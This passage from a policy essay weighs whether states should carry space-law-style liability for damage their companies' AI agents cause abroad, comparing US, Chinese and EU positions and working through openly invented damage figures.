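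The United States is the furthest from accepting responsibility. President Trump has said that he does not mind guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). To accept responsibility, his government would also have to abandon the established American position that states have no general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization, alongside an action plan on safety, common standards and access for developing countries. China did not offer in the plan to take responsibility for its companies' conduct abroad.

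The European Union regulates AI companies that sell in its market, and in 2024 it and its member states declared that due diligence applies in cyberspace. A treaty that spelled out what due diligence requires for AI agents would therefore fit its position, but making states directly responsible for the agents' conduct would be a large step even for the EU.

### Who would gain and who would lose

The countries with the leading AI companies have the most to lose from an Article VI rule. Their companies run the most agents, so they would receive the most claims, and a state's liability in space law has no upper limit. A country with few developers would give up very little by joining, so its support is weak evidence that the United States or China would accept the same terms.

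The reply is that these countries are also vulnerable to foreign AI agents. American hospitals, banks and government agencies depend heavily on computers that such agents can reach, and the United States would want a government to complain to if a Chinese company's agent damaged them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that in one year American companies' agents cause $900 million of damage abroad, and foreign companies' agents cause $300 million of damage in the United States. The United States would pay $600 million more than it received. If its licenses let it recover 90% of what it paid from the companies and their insurers, the government would bear only $90 million, and American victims would receive $300 million. American AI companies and their insurers would bear the other $810 million, and the companies would probably lobby hard against the treaty.

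Exposure to foreign agents therefore gives Washington a reason to want some rule, but not yet a strong reason to accept unlimited direct responsibility. It would be easier to accept a narrower agreement that required rapid notification, access to logs, and payment of the victim's investigation and repair costs up to a cap, with a commission whose decisions are binding. The Soviet Union's C$3 million payment and SpaceX's promise to the Bahamas suggest that the responsible party will pay when the bill is small and the dispute is embarrassing. They are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a bill for billions of dollars.
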